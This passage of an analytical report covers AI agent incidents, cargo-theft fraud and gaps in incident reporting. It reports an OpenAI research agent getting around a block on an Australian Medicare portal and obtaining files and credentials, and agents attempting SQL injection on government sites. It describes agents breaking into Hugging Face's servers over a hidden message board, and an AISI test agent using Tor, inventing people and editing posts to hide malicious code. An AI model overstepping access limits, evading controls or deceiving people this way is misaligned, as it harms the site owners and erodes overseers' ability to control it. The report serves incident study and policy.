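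In Lynn, however, the papers and credentials all appeared legitimate. The only oddity staff noticed was the missing name on the trucks, which an agent working only from documents would not have seen.

Agents also leave people less time for second thoughts. C.H. Robinson says that carriers book the loads its AI recommends four times faster, and presents this as an advantage. Since the theft, Global Protection has deliberately slowed its releases. It now requires truck numbers and drivers' names on the shipping papers before arrival, and staff confirm each driver's identity with the broker.

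These checks would stop a stranger who turns up with copied papers, but they might not have stopped this theft. The thieves had hired the drivers and could have used the carrier's stolen account to send the drivers' real names in advance. Calling the carrier on a number from earlier business would have been a better test, because the carrier knew nothing about the load.

### When the thief answers the phone

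Truck News' *Phone number spoofing emerges as a new cargo theft tactic* reports that thieves fake the number shown on a driver's or dispatcher's phone and then ask for an urgent change of route. The usual advice is to hang up and call the number already on file, which defeats this trick, and an agent could follow the same rule.

Checking a carrier's contact details against those on file fails if a thief has changed the file. *Commercial Carrier Journal* recommends calling the number registered with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking. But the FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) warns that thieves alter carriers' contact details in that register too. An AI agent that looked up the registered number could then call the thief and record a successful verification.

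Thieves may also control the carrier's real phone line. In FreightWaves' *Inside a call with a freight scammer*, a man who admits that a load is gone says his group can sometimes get calls meant for the carrier. His word is poor evidence of how often this works, but Land Line's *Don’t be a turkey* reports that CargoNet also describes thieves taking over carriers' email and phone systems. Anyone who calls a carrier to check on a load therefore needs evidence from a source the thief does not control, such as a sensor on the trailer or a contact the shipper has met in person.

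### How much freight thieves take

The usual baseline for cargo theft comes from CargoNet, part of the insurance-data company Verisk. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) estimates losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million, 60% more than in 2024. Confirmed thefts rose 18% to 2,646, and their average value rose 36% to $273,990.

Multiplying those last two numbers gives the $725 million, so CargoNet appears to have assigned the average value to thefts with no reported value. If so, a few very large thefts can raise the estimate for all of those. The FBI's notice repeats CargoNet's figures without independently confirming them.

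Cargo theft losses have kept rising while reported incidents have fallen. CargoNet recorded 547 incidents in the third quarter of 2026, a third fewer than a year earlier, according to Land Line's *Cargo thieves are getting better returns while putting in less work* (2026). But estimated losses for the year had reached $718.9 million by the end of September, almost as much as in all of 2025.

Other estimates are far higher. ThaiCERT's *Cyberattacks Fuel Cargo Theft in the Logistics Industry, Causing Billions in Losses* (2026) reports a figure of $6.6 billion for North America in 2025 from the security company Proofpoint, and says it covers only thefts that began with a digital intrusion. That is nine times CargoNet's total for all thefts, so the two figures cannot be measuring the same thing. Project44's announcement of a theft-prevention product cites a US government estimate of up to $35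 billion a year. CargoNet's figure is the most useful for tracking change because it counts reported incidents by a stated method, though it probably misses many thefts. None of these totals shows how much an agent contributed to any loss.

### Failures that show up at a loading dock

The companies in the Lynn theft learned of it two days after the trucks left, when the receiver in Pennsylvania, which had no part in the booking, reported that nothing had arrived. According to the FBI, a hijacked carrier may also first hear of the fraud from brokers asking about missing loads. Similarly, people came to collect rental cars for which PocketOS's customers had no record.

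A changed destination is easy to reverse while the truck is moving, because another message can send it back. Once the goods are unloaded, recovery depends on finding them. Police traced the trucks from Lynn with licence-plate cameras, but Global Protection told Truck News that it had recovered none of the cargo. A signed record of who approved the new address, like the signatures payment companies now use, might help settle who was to blame but would not recover the goods.

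Blame is also hard to settle. Global Protection has claimed against its broker, and the broker is pursuing the hacked carrier, which never had the load. If an AI agent had accepted the false bid, the agent's supplier might have joined the dispute.

Agents may also shorten the delay. project44's product detects trucks that leave their expected route or stop for too long. An agent then contacts the carrier and escalates the case if it gets no answer. The company claims this reduces the time between detection and resolution to minutes, but gives no recovery rates. The weak point is again the carrier's answer. Lewis says thieves send AI-made pictures of broken-down trucks to explain delays, so an agent that closed a case based on such a picture would help the thief. Engine data would be better evidence of a breakdown.

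### Why there are no known agent failures

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an outsider hijacking an AI freight agent, or of such an agent misdirecting a shipment by its own mistake. The FBI and CargoNet describe deceived people and stolen accounts, and Wilkens warns about agents without naming one that failed. Warehouse operators and AI incident databases may have cases that the trucking press has missed.

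Low deployment is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. C.H. Robinson claims three million tasks, so a serious failure in one of every 100,000 would mean about thirty failures. Either such failures are rarer than that, or people outside the company do not hear of them.

The limits on agents' work could make serious failures rare. A wrong price quote or a badly timed appointment costs some money, but it doesn't lead to the loss of a truckload of cargo. Wilkens recommends narrow permissions and hard limits on what an agent may do without a person involved, but companies publish little about what their agents are allowed to do. C.H. Robinson lists securing carriers and handling invoices among its agents' tasks, and both are close to the decisions that thieves exploit.

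Incidents may also be under-reported. Truck News cites experts who say that many cargo thefts go unreported because companies fear for their reputations or insurance premiums. In June, NMFTA opened an anonymous portal for reporting freight fraud and cyber threats. An agent's mistake may also be taken for an ordinary problem. Missed pickups were common before agents existed, so a shipper whose truck fails to come has little reason to suspect the software that booked it. CargoNet's reports separate thefts from fictitious pickups, but these categories do not show whether a person or an agent accepted the false message.

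Thieves may not need to attack agents yet. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) identifies compromised business email as the main entry point for many of the quarter's most sophisticated thefts. One stolen account can let a thief find a valuable load, impersonate a trusted company and alter the shipment. As long as this works on people, the lack of hijacked freight agents is little evidence of how well agents would resist an attack.

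## What is exposed in public services?

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent looking for health statistics got into the non-public part of an Australian Medicare website. The case is well documented, unlike any agent failure in logistics, and the Australian government has released many of its emails about it. No Australian agency had deployed the agent. Governments therefore face risks from agents that other people send to their sites as well as from their own.

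### Agents that governments deploy

The US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, has been working to link AI to agency data. The UK is piloting an agent on GOV.UK, its main website for public services.

A model connected to agency data can only read it, unless the agency also gives the model a tool for writing. Similarly, an agent on a public website changes a record if it submits a citizen's benefit claim, but not if it only tells her which benefit she may claim.

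Australia's government decided in November 2025 to give all federal public servants access to generative AI through GovAI and GovAI Chat, according to Mondaq's *Top five trends for Australian government legal practice 2026*. Services Australia, which runs Medicare (the public health insurance scheme) and the welfare program Centrelink, also uses AI in customer-facing tools and internal systems. Access to a chat service does not let a model change anyone's record, though an official might copy a wrong answer into a benefit decision.

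When an agency gives an agent tools for taking actions, the possible damage depends on whose access rights the agent uses. If a welfare claimant asks an agent to update her bank details and it has only her rights, someone who hijacks it could divert her payments but nobody else's. A caseworker's agent might have access to thousands of files, and would also read letters and attachments from the public. A hostile attachment could then affect people who have never dealt with its sender. Under the rule that David C passes on, the agent should have only the sender's privileges while it reads the attachment. But the caseworker may need to compare the letter with records that the sender isn't allowed to see.

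An agent's mistake could spread further when programs share records. A bill introduced in October 2025 would let Services Australia share more information between Medicare, Centrelink and the Child Support program, so that people don't have to repeat their stories. If an agent entered a wrong income in one program, the error could reach the others.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service gives researchers aggregate figures, such as how much Medicare spends on a type of treatment. OpenAI had asked a model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI uses many such questions in training and evaluation to teach models to find and interpret published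 information. This model was for internal use only and did not have all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

Information Age reconstructed what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. It then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, which probably explains why Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives that date.

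Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent before it found a way around the block. According to OpenAI, the agent then looked through technical information and source code, still trying to find the spending figure. There is no sign that an outsider had hijacked it, and its task did not require breaking in. It overstepped unprompted, as the gym-booking assistant did, and in both cases the system's own authorisation checks should have stopped the agent. The gym could ask its customer about the agent, but Services Australia had no connection with the agent's operator and did not know for twelve weeks that an operator was involved.

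### What the agent read and wrote

OpenAI has given two accounts that differ on an important point. Its security team told Services Australia on 10 September that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It reported no sign that the model had deleted anything, kept a way to regain access, or seen credentials, personal details or individual patients' records.

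OpenAI's later statement, published on 28 September, says the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials. It repeats that the model did not access individual patient records. The addition of credentials may reflect further investigation, but it matters because a stolen credential can give access to other systems. A briefing prepared for Gallagher on 18 September relied on the earlier statement and said there was no evidence of access to credentials.

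The finding about patient records rests mainly on OpenAI's review. The finding is plausible because the portal was a standalone system for aggregate data, and Albanese described it as non-sensitive. Services Australia's security team also checked its own logs for any activity by the model that OpenAI had not reported.

OpenAI's statement covers three other Australian bodies as well:

- The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public mapping tool, which returned application settings and operational logs to a model. The model did not access individuals' crime records.
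- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this was meant to be accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. Their attempts to bypass access controls failed.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had earlier called the contact with these three bodies "entirely normal". That seems too generous a description when an agent tries to bypass access controls, even if it fails.

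### From the breach to the prime minister's office

News reports often mention a nine-day delay, but that is only the last part of a much longer one.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
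| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | 90 | The agency's security chief briefs Gallagher's senior advisers |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

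OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It found the incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, which may excuse some of the first 54 days. The next 29 are harder to excuse, because the company already had an internal record. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting does not show that Altman knew about the breach at the time.

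The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on a Thursday, but staff did not notice it for almost 36 hours and began testing its claim only after the weekend. They took the portal offline the same day they confirmed the vulnerability.

They were slower to tell people outside cybersecurity. The agency rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable as a measure of harm to the portal. But an unreleased model had broken into a government system while answering a question about skin medicines, and that deserved attention even if it had read only file names. When Gallagher's office asked on 19 September whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the security chief, Garrett McDonald, said it was not. His team had concentrated on verifying the flaw and limiting the damage.

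The documents also show officials worrying about publicity. After OpenAI disclosed six incidents elsewhere, a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether the company would soon publish this one. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make the breach public unless both sides consented. Albanese announced the breach later that month.

### Australia's response

Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better-protected open data site. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

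OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives models stored copies of web pages instead. This is a stronger fix than telling models to respect access controls, because a model that can reach only a stored copy cannot break into the original site. But it protects governments only from OpenAI's research agents. The company also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

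The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all eighteen of its recommendations on 10 November. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government will set up an AI safety regulator. Legislation should follow in 2027. The plans are less settled than some coverage suggests. The review asks officials to consider mandatory incident reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. A new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system remains an option under study.

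Services Australia took part in the review. The government published the recommendations but not the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders can't check how the review judged the agency's nine days. The tabled emails remain the best public evidence.

HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants criminal law to account for what AI systems do, so that companies can't escape responsibility by saying they did not know. The gym case raised the same difficulty.

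### Failed attempts on US and Canadian sites

Australia learned of the breach from the company that caused it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-government lab that evaluates AI systems, and several other organisations found similar activity without access to any AI company's records. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched two public sources: Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies, and urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses.

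Agents had apparently used the archive to reach government sites, and the archive kept a record of what they requested and when. On 17 June, two days before the Medicare breach, they made more than 200,000 requests for US Department of Education data on civil rights in schools, an average of more than two a second. The requests included one crude, failed attempt at SQL injection, an old type of database attack. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

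The agents appear to have been trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts online. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related bullying. The agents' requests specified the same year, states and type of harassment. As in the Medicare case, nobody seems to have asked the agents to hack anything.

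More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the benchmark question. This makes OpenAI the most likely source, but it isn't proof, because anyone can run a public benchmark or add a tag to a request. In its account of the Australian incidents, OpenAI says that its agents fetched data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party browsing and download services. Using a web archive to reach a government site fits that description, which gives some further support to OpenAI being the source.

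The evidence about Canada is weaker. On 28 May and 9 June, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada from agents that seemed to be looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen requests contained attempted attacks, all apparently unsuccessful. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those in cases they do attribute to the company. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no sign of a compromise.

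| Sites | Where the evidence comes from | Was it OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Census Bureau | OpenAI's own review | Yes, OpenAI says so |
| Department of Education | Public web archive | Probably |
| Library and Archives Canada | Public web archive | Uncertain |
| Other US federal and state sites | Public web archive and scanning service | Unclear in some cases |

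OpenAI's disclosure about the SEC and the Census Bureau concerns public information. The company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts and no changes to data, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The last row of the table includes sites of the White House, the Justice Department and agencies in five states. Agents often used the sites in that row in unintended ways and sometimes broke explicit usage policies, but Cable and colleagues found no case in which they obtained non-public information.

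These findings can't show how often agents attack government sites. The researchers could see only activity that passed through a public service, and an agent that contacts a site directly leaves no trace in a Portuguese archive. When an agent goes through an archive, the government agency's logs presumably show the archive's address, so the activity could look like somebody preserving web pages. Blocking that address would also block people with good reasons to keep copies of government records.

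### Attacks by people using AI tools

Between October and December 2026, officials linked attacks on the European Commission, the UK Department for Work and Pensions and Canada's export-permit system to people using AI tools. These attacks belong to the third kind of event, in which people use AI against ordinary systems. They were not failures of agents those governments had deployed.

Canada has confirmed that its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, discovered a breach of the New Export Controls Online System on 25 November and restored the service on 28 November. Companies use the system to apply for permits to import or export controlled goods, such as firearms. BetaKit reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents.

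AI's role is less certain than the breach. Canada's chief information officer said that unauthorised activity across government networks over several weeks appeared to be the work of attackers using AI tools. The foreign minister described the permit breach as related. Neither statement establishes what the AI did. Attackers might have used it to find the weakness, write code or sort through documents afterwards, and each use would require a different response.

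BetaKit's list of the year's incidents against governments includes both the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the Australian case, though the Australian case involved a company's research agent and, as far as anyone has shown, no malicious person. Counting them together may be a fair way to measure pressure on government systems, but it doesn't show much about how often agents overstep. A defence that works for one may also not work for the other. OpenAI could stop its own research agents by cutting off their internet access, which nobody can do to a criminal group.

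### Old systems, open doors and captive users

Banks and freight companies also run old software, but governments often have to keep outdated systems running because people rely on them and no replacement is ready. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, and Services Australia's executives were discussing options for retiring it the day after they took it offline. Burke says the time between someone finding a vulnerability and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He gave no source in the reported remarks, and the figure must vary greatly between systems. If he is roughly right, an agency that takes five days to confirm a flaw needs other protection in the meantime.

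Several banks have blocked outside agents. Public bodies have less freedom to do so because they publish statistics, forms and legal information for anyone to use. They can still limit how many requests a visitor makes, which would have slowed the 200,000 requests to the Department of Education. But a strict limit also hinders researchers who download large datasets, and an agent can evade it by spreading its requests over several intermediaries.

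An agency's duty to respond to requests also leaves it exposed, even when its systems are secure. In Australia, people have used AI to generate large numbers of anonymous freedom-of-information requests, raising concerns that answering them takes staff away from other work. A bill introduced in September 2025 would end anonymous requests. This would make it harder to flood an agency with requests, but would also hinder people who want information about an agency and fear retaliation for asking.

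Open data is easier to protect when it is kept separate from other systems. If an agency publishes its figures as files on a separate site, an agent can download all of them without accessing an internal system. Moving the Medicare statistics to data.gov.au is a step in this direction. This may not be enough when the published figures don't answer an agent's question, which is the kind of question that the Medicare breach began with. The agency's other systems therefore still need their own checks.

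Taking a service offline protects its data but can harm the people who need it. When the Medicare portal went offline, researchers lost a source of statistics that they rarely needed urgently. An exporter waiting for a permit is worse off, because no other office can issue one. Canada warned that it might take more public websites offline while it applied security patches. Each agency would have to weigh the risk of another breach against the harm to people waiting for a decision.

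A person who lives on Centrelink payments cannot switch to another agency, whereas a bank customer who distrusts the bank's AI agents can move their money. If an AI agent wrongly changed a claimant's income record, the claimant might miss a rent payment before anyone corrected the error. An agency that lets AI agents change such records would therefore need a way for claimants to reach a person who can restore a payment quickly, even before the agency has worked out what went wrong.

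## Who notices when an agent fails?

How long an agent's failure lasts depends partly on who can see its effects and whether they have a reason to look. A benefit claimant whose payment rises by mistake may say nothing, and the error can stay in her file for years.

### First signs in nine cases

In each case below, an agent or one of its tools did something that the people affected had not authorised. "Operator" means the organisation running the agent. Cases with a known delay come first, ordered from shortest to longest delay.

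| Case | Who noticed first | Sign | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym waiting list | The agent's user | The agent's own message | None, apparently |
| PocketOS database | The agent's user | The live data was gone | Within ten minutes |
| Hugging Face servers | The company under attack | Linked security signals | Up to two and a half days |
| UK AI Security Institute test runs | The operator | Data leaving through an anonymity network | Up to three days |
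| postmark-mcp | Outside researchers | Code that copied emails | Up to nine days |
| Instagram accounts | Unclear | Meta found the flaw as attack instructions spread online | 44 days |
| Medicare portal | The operator, OpenAI | A review of past runs | Up to 54 days |
| SaaStr database | The agent's user | The live data was gone | Unknown |
| US Department of Education website | Outside researchers | Requests kept in a public web archive | Unknown |

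Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion quickly because he needed the missing data. When an agent only reads or copies data, the owner still has it and can keep working without noticing. The table's nine cases are too few for averages, and it includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

The person who finds out about an agent's failure is not always the person harmed by it. Andrew learned about the cancelled gym place from his agent, but it is unclear whether the stranger who lost the place ever found out why.

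### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that a system of autonomous agents had broken into its production servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise in its security records. Several warnings, taken together, revealed the intrusion.

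According to the company timeline relayed in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered on Saturday 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

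Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

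The log showed what the agents had done but not whose they were. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model the agents had used.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs without recognising their importance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to the message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, but the people leading the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating through the message board.

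Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the next steps from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems and began the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruders had used them in the attack. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the intruders, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

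OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its servers.

The dates on OpenAI's side come mostly from OpenAI itself. It commissioned a review from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July, so the review is better evidence of how the agents behaved than of how well OpenAI responded to the signs.

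### A traffic alert at the AI Security Institute

On the morning of 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The system was running agents on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began checking an agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

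Staff then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, with automated scans and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. The earliest happened on 25 July, three days before the alert. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two, both in a single run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber filters, and some tasks wrongly appeared impossible to solve by permitted means, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

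The discovery involved some luck, because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub and its traffic stood out. An agent that posted through an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert, since AISI had only general network monitoring and none designed for the test. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Outsiders probably noticed a problem before AISI did. The agent had invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, which shows it was still running. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. These people could judge that the code was dangerous, but because the identities were fake, they had no obvious way to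 trace it to a government test. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

### What gets into the public record

Human editors at the AI Incident Database group press reports of the same event under one number. The PocketOS entry is based on three articles, which appeared after Crane published his own account. If he had restored a recent backup and told nobody, there would probably be no entry.

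The OECD's monitor automatically collects news from around the world and uses AI to summarise and classify each event. It covers incidents and also hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. For example, the entry *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026) covers news of research on agents' safety practices and is classed as a hazard, with no direct harm reported.

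A third collection, *The Agent Incident Registry*, concentrates on agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source and required a supporting quotation for every record. After merging duplicates, they reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. They acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

| Collection | Period | Records | How many involve agents |
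|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Added May–July 2026 | 148 | 11, in a group that also covers cybersecurity and operational misuse |
| OECD monitor | All entries to early December 2026 | About 19,565 | No separate count |
| Agent Incident Registry | 2022 to 5 September 2026 | 487 | An agent acted in 380 |

The database's eleven entries mix all three kinds of event. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups the hijacking of Meta's support assistant with a personal agent's reported attempt to delete its user's emails after she told it to stop, and with a ransomware operator's use of a language model against a company's database.

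The choice of what to research also affects the counts. At least fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, more than the whole agent group. Atherton, who edits the database, had come across reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and searched older local news for earlier ones. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Several agent cases from late July also missed the cutoff and will appear in the next roundup.

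Kumar's registry has a similar problem, because the share of its records that involve real harm depends heavily on who publishes what. One security website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took an action, and most of those 75 were demonstrations that hurt nobody. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, but in 31% when that website's records are excluded.

These collections are likely to miss quiet errors. In the registry, 92 records describe safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. Near misses are presumably more common than this suggests, but people seldom publish them. Reporters are even less likely to cover a wrong income figure in a benefit file, particularly if an official corrects it without asking who entered it. Cyera's count of 188 damaging cases with no attacker is roughly twice the registry's, which shows how much such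 totals depend on each collector's sources and rules.

The same bias appears in research on other AI harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that its method favoured acute, legally visible and socially alarming events. Slow or cumulative harm is harder to record because it may have no specific date.

### Do more reports mean more failures?

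Public counts of incidents have grown. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, compared with 148 from May to July. The OECD total rose by about 1,900 between mid-September and early December. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise may come from heavier coverage of AI.

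Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a count of reports combines. In simplified form:

reports = use × harm rate × share of harms reported

Agents can change who notices a failure because their actions leave traces in shared systems. Usually only the customer and the provider can see a wrong answer in a private chat. A wrong refund also appears in the shop's accounts and the payment company's records, where other people may find it.

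Suppose the online shop's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. If 2% of those 100 mistakes become public, the press can report two. The shop then replaces the chatbot with an agent that makes only 50 serious mistakes a month. Because these mistakes involve money, 10% of them become public. The press can now report five, more than twice as many as before, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes.

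The total number of agent failures has probably risen all the same. ChatGPT users' MCP calls rose 98-fold between January and August 2026, so failures per call would have had to fall by about 99% to keep the total from rising. Such a large improvement in seven months seems unlikely, though this is not proof, because the calls include harmless reads. The total can rise even if agents become more reliable, because people are using them so much more.

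Dividing the AI Incident Database's new entries by those calls wouldn't show how safe agents are, because most entries have nothing to do with agents and human editors can process only so many. Entries rose by about a third while calls rose nearly a hundredfold, so the ratio would make agents appear dozens of times safer within a year.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases at once. Similarly, each campaign has one record in the registry, no matter how many people it affects.

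Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends in harm and use between two periods, since a constant reporting bias affects both periods equally. The comparison works less well when companies replace chatbots with agents, because the share of mistakes that people notice may change at the same time.

In the registry, 54% of records about fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to autonomy, because the assistant records are mostly researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, while the autonomous ones include many more incidents from actual use.

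To tell whether its agents are becoming less reliable, a company needs to know how many actions of a given kind they took and how many were wrong, including errors nobody reported. Suppose the refund agent issued 200,000 refunds in a year, and staff checked 2,000 at random and found ten wrong. That gives an error rate of 0.5%, or about 1,000 wrong refunds in all. If customers and accountants had reported only 40 of them, about 96% would have gone unreported. Repeating the audit a year later would show separately whether use, the error rate or the share reported had changed.

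Few companies publish such figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to plot incidents against usage for advanced AI as a whole, and discusses biases in both measures. It also calls for insurers to combine private data from policyholders with public reports. This could reveal losses that never reach the press, since companies have a reason to tell their insurers about losses they want to recover. Several of the report's contributors work in insurance and stand to benefit from a larger market for AI cover, but that does not weaken the case for better data.

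### Who must report a failure

Laws written specifically for AI incidents cover few cases. The table lists the main laws, with US disclosure rules for cyber incidents for comparison.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | In force |
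| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | High-risk duties postponed |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | State Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events | The state | Starts in 2027 |
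| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | Listed companies | Material cyber incidents | Investors, through public filings | In force |

National Law Review reports that an EU amendment in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even when companies report, the public may learn little. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports in the EU go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the state laws don't require public disclosure.

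Financial rules don't fill this reporting gap. The OCC's non-binding framework adds no reporting duty. The SEC requires companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter enough to investors, but an agent's mistake may not count as a cyber incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' SEC filings. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost it nothing or the cost had gone undisclosed. The study excluded unlisted companies, although one of them, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

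General laws sometimes cover cases that AI laws miss. For example, Meta notified Maine and Nebraska about the Instagram takeovers. State officials can also demand information after an incident becomes public. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's 83-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach illustrates several of these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU and the two US states required AI-specific incident reports. California's law covers OpenAI, but an intrusion into a statistics portal would probably not have met its reporting threshold, and any report would have gone to the state. A duty to notify the affected organisation promptly could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI recording the incident and reporting it. It would have done little to shorten the 54 days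 before that unless OpenAI had also been required to look for such incidents sooner.

An incident report needs to be informative as well as prompt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft EU code asked companies to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, without explaining how to do so or what information to use. Services Australia could have supplied its portal's logs, but only OpenAI had the record of what its agent had been asked to do and had tried beforehand.

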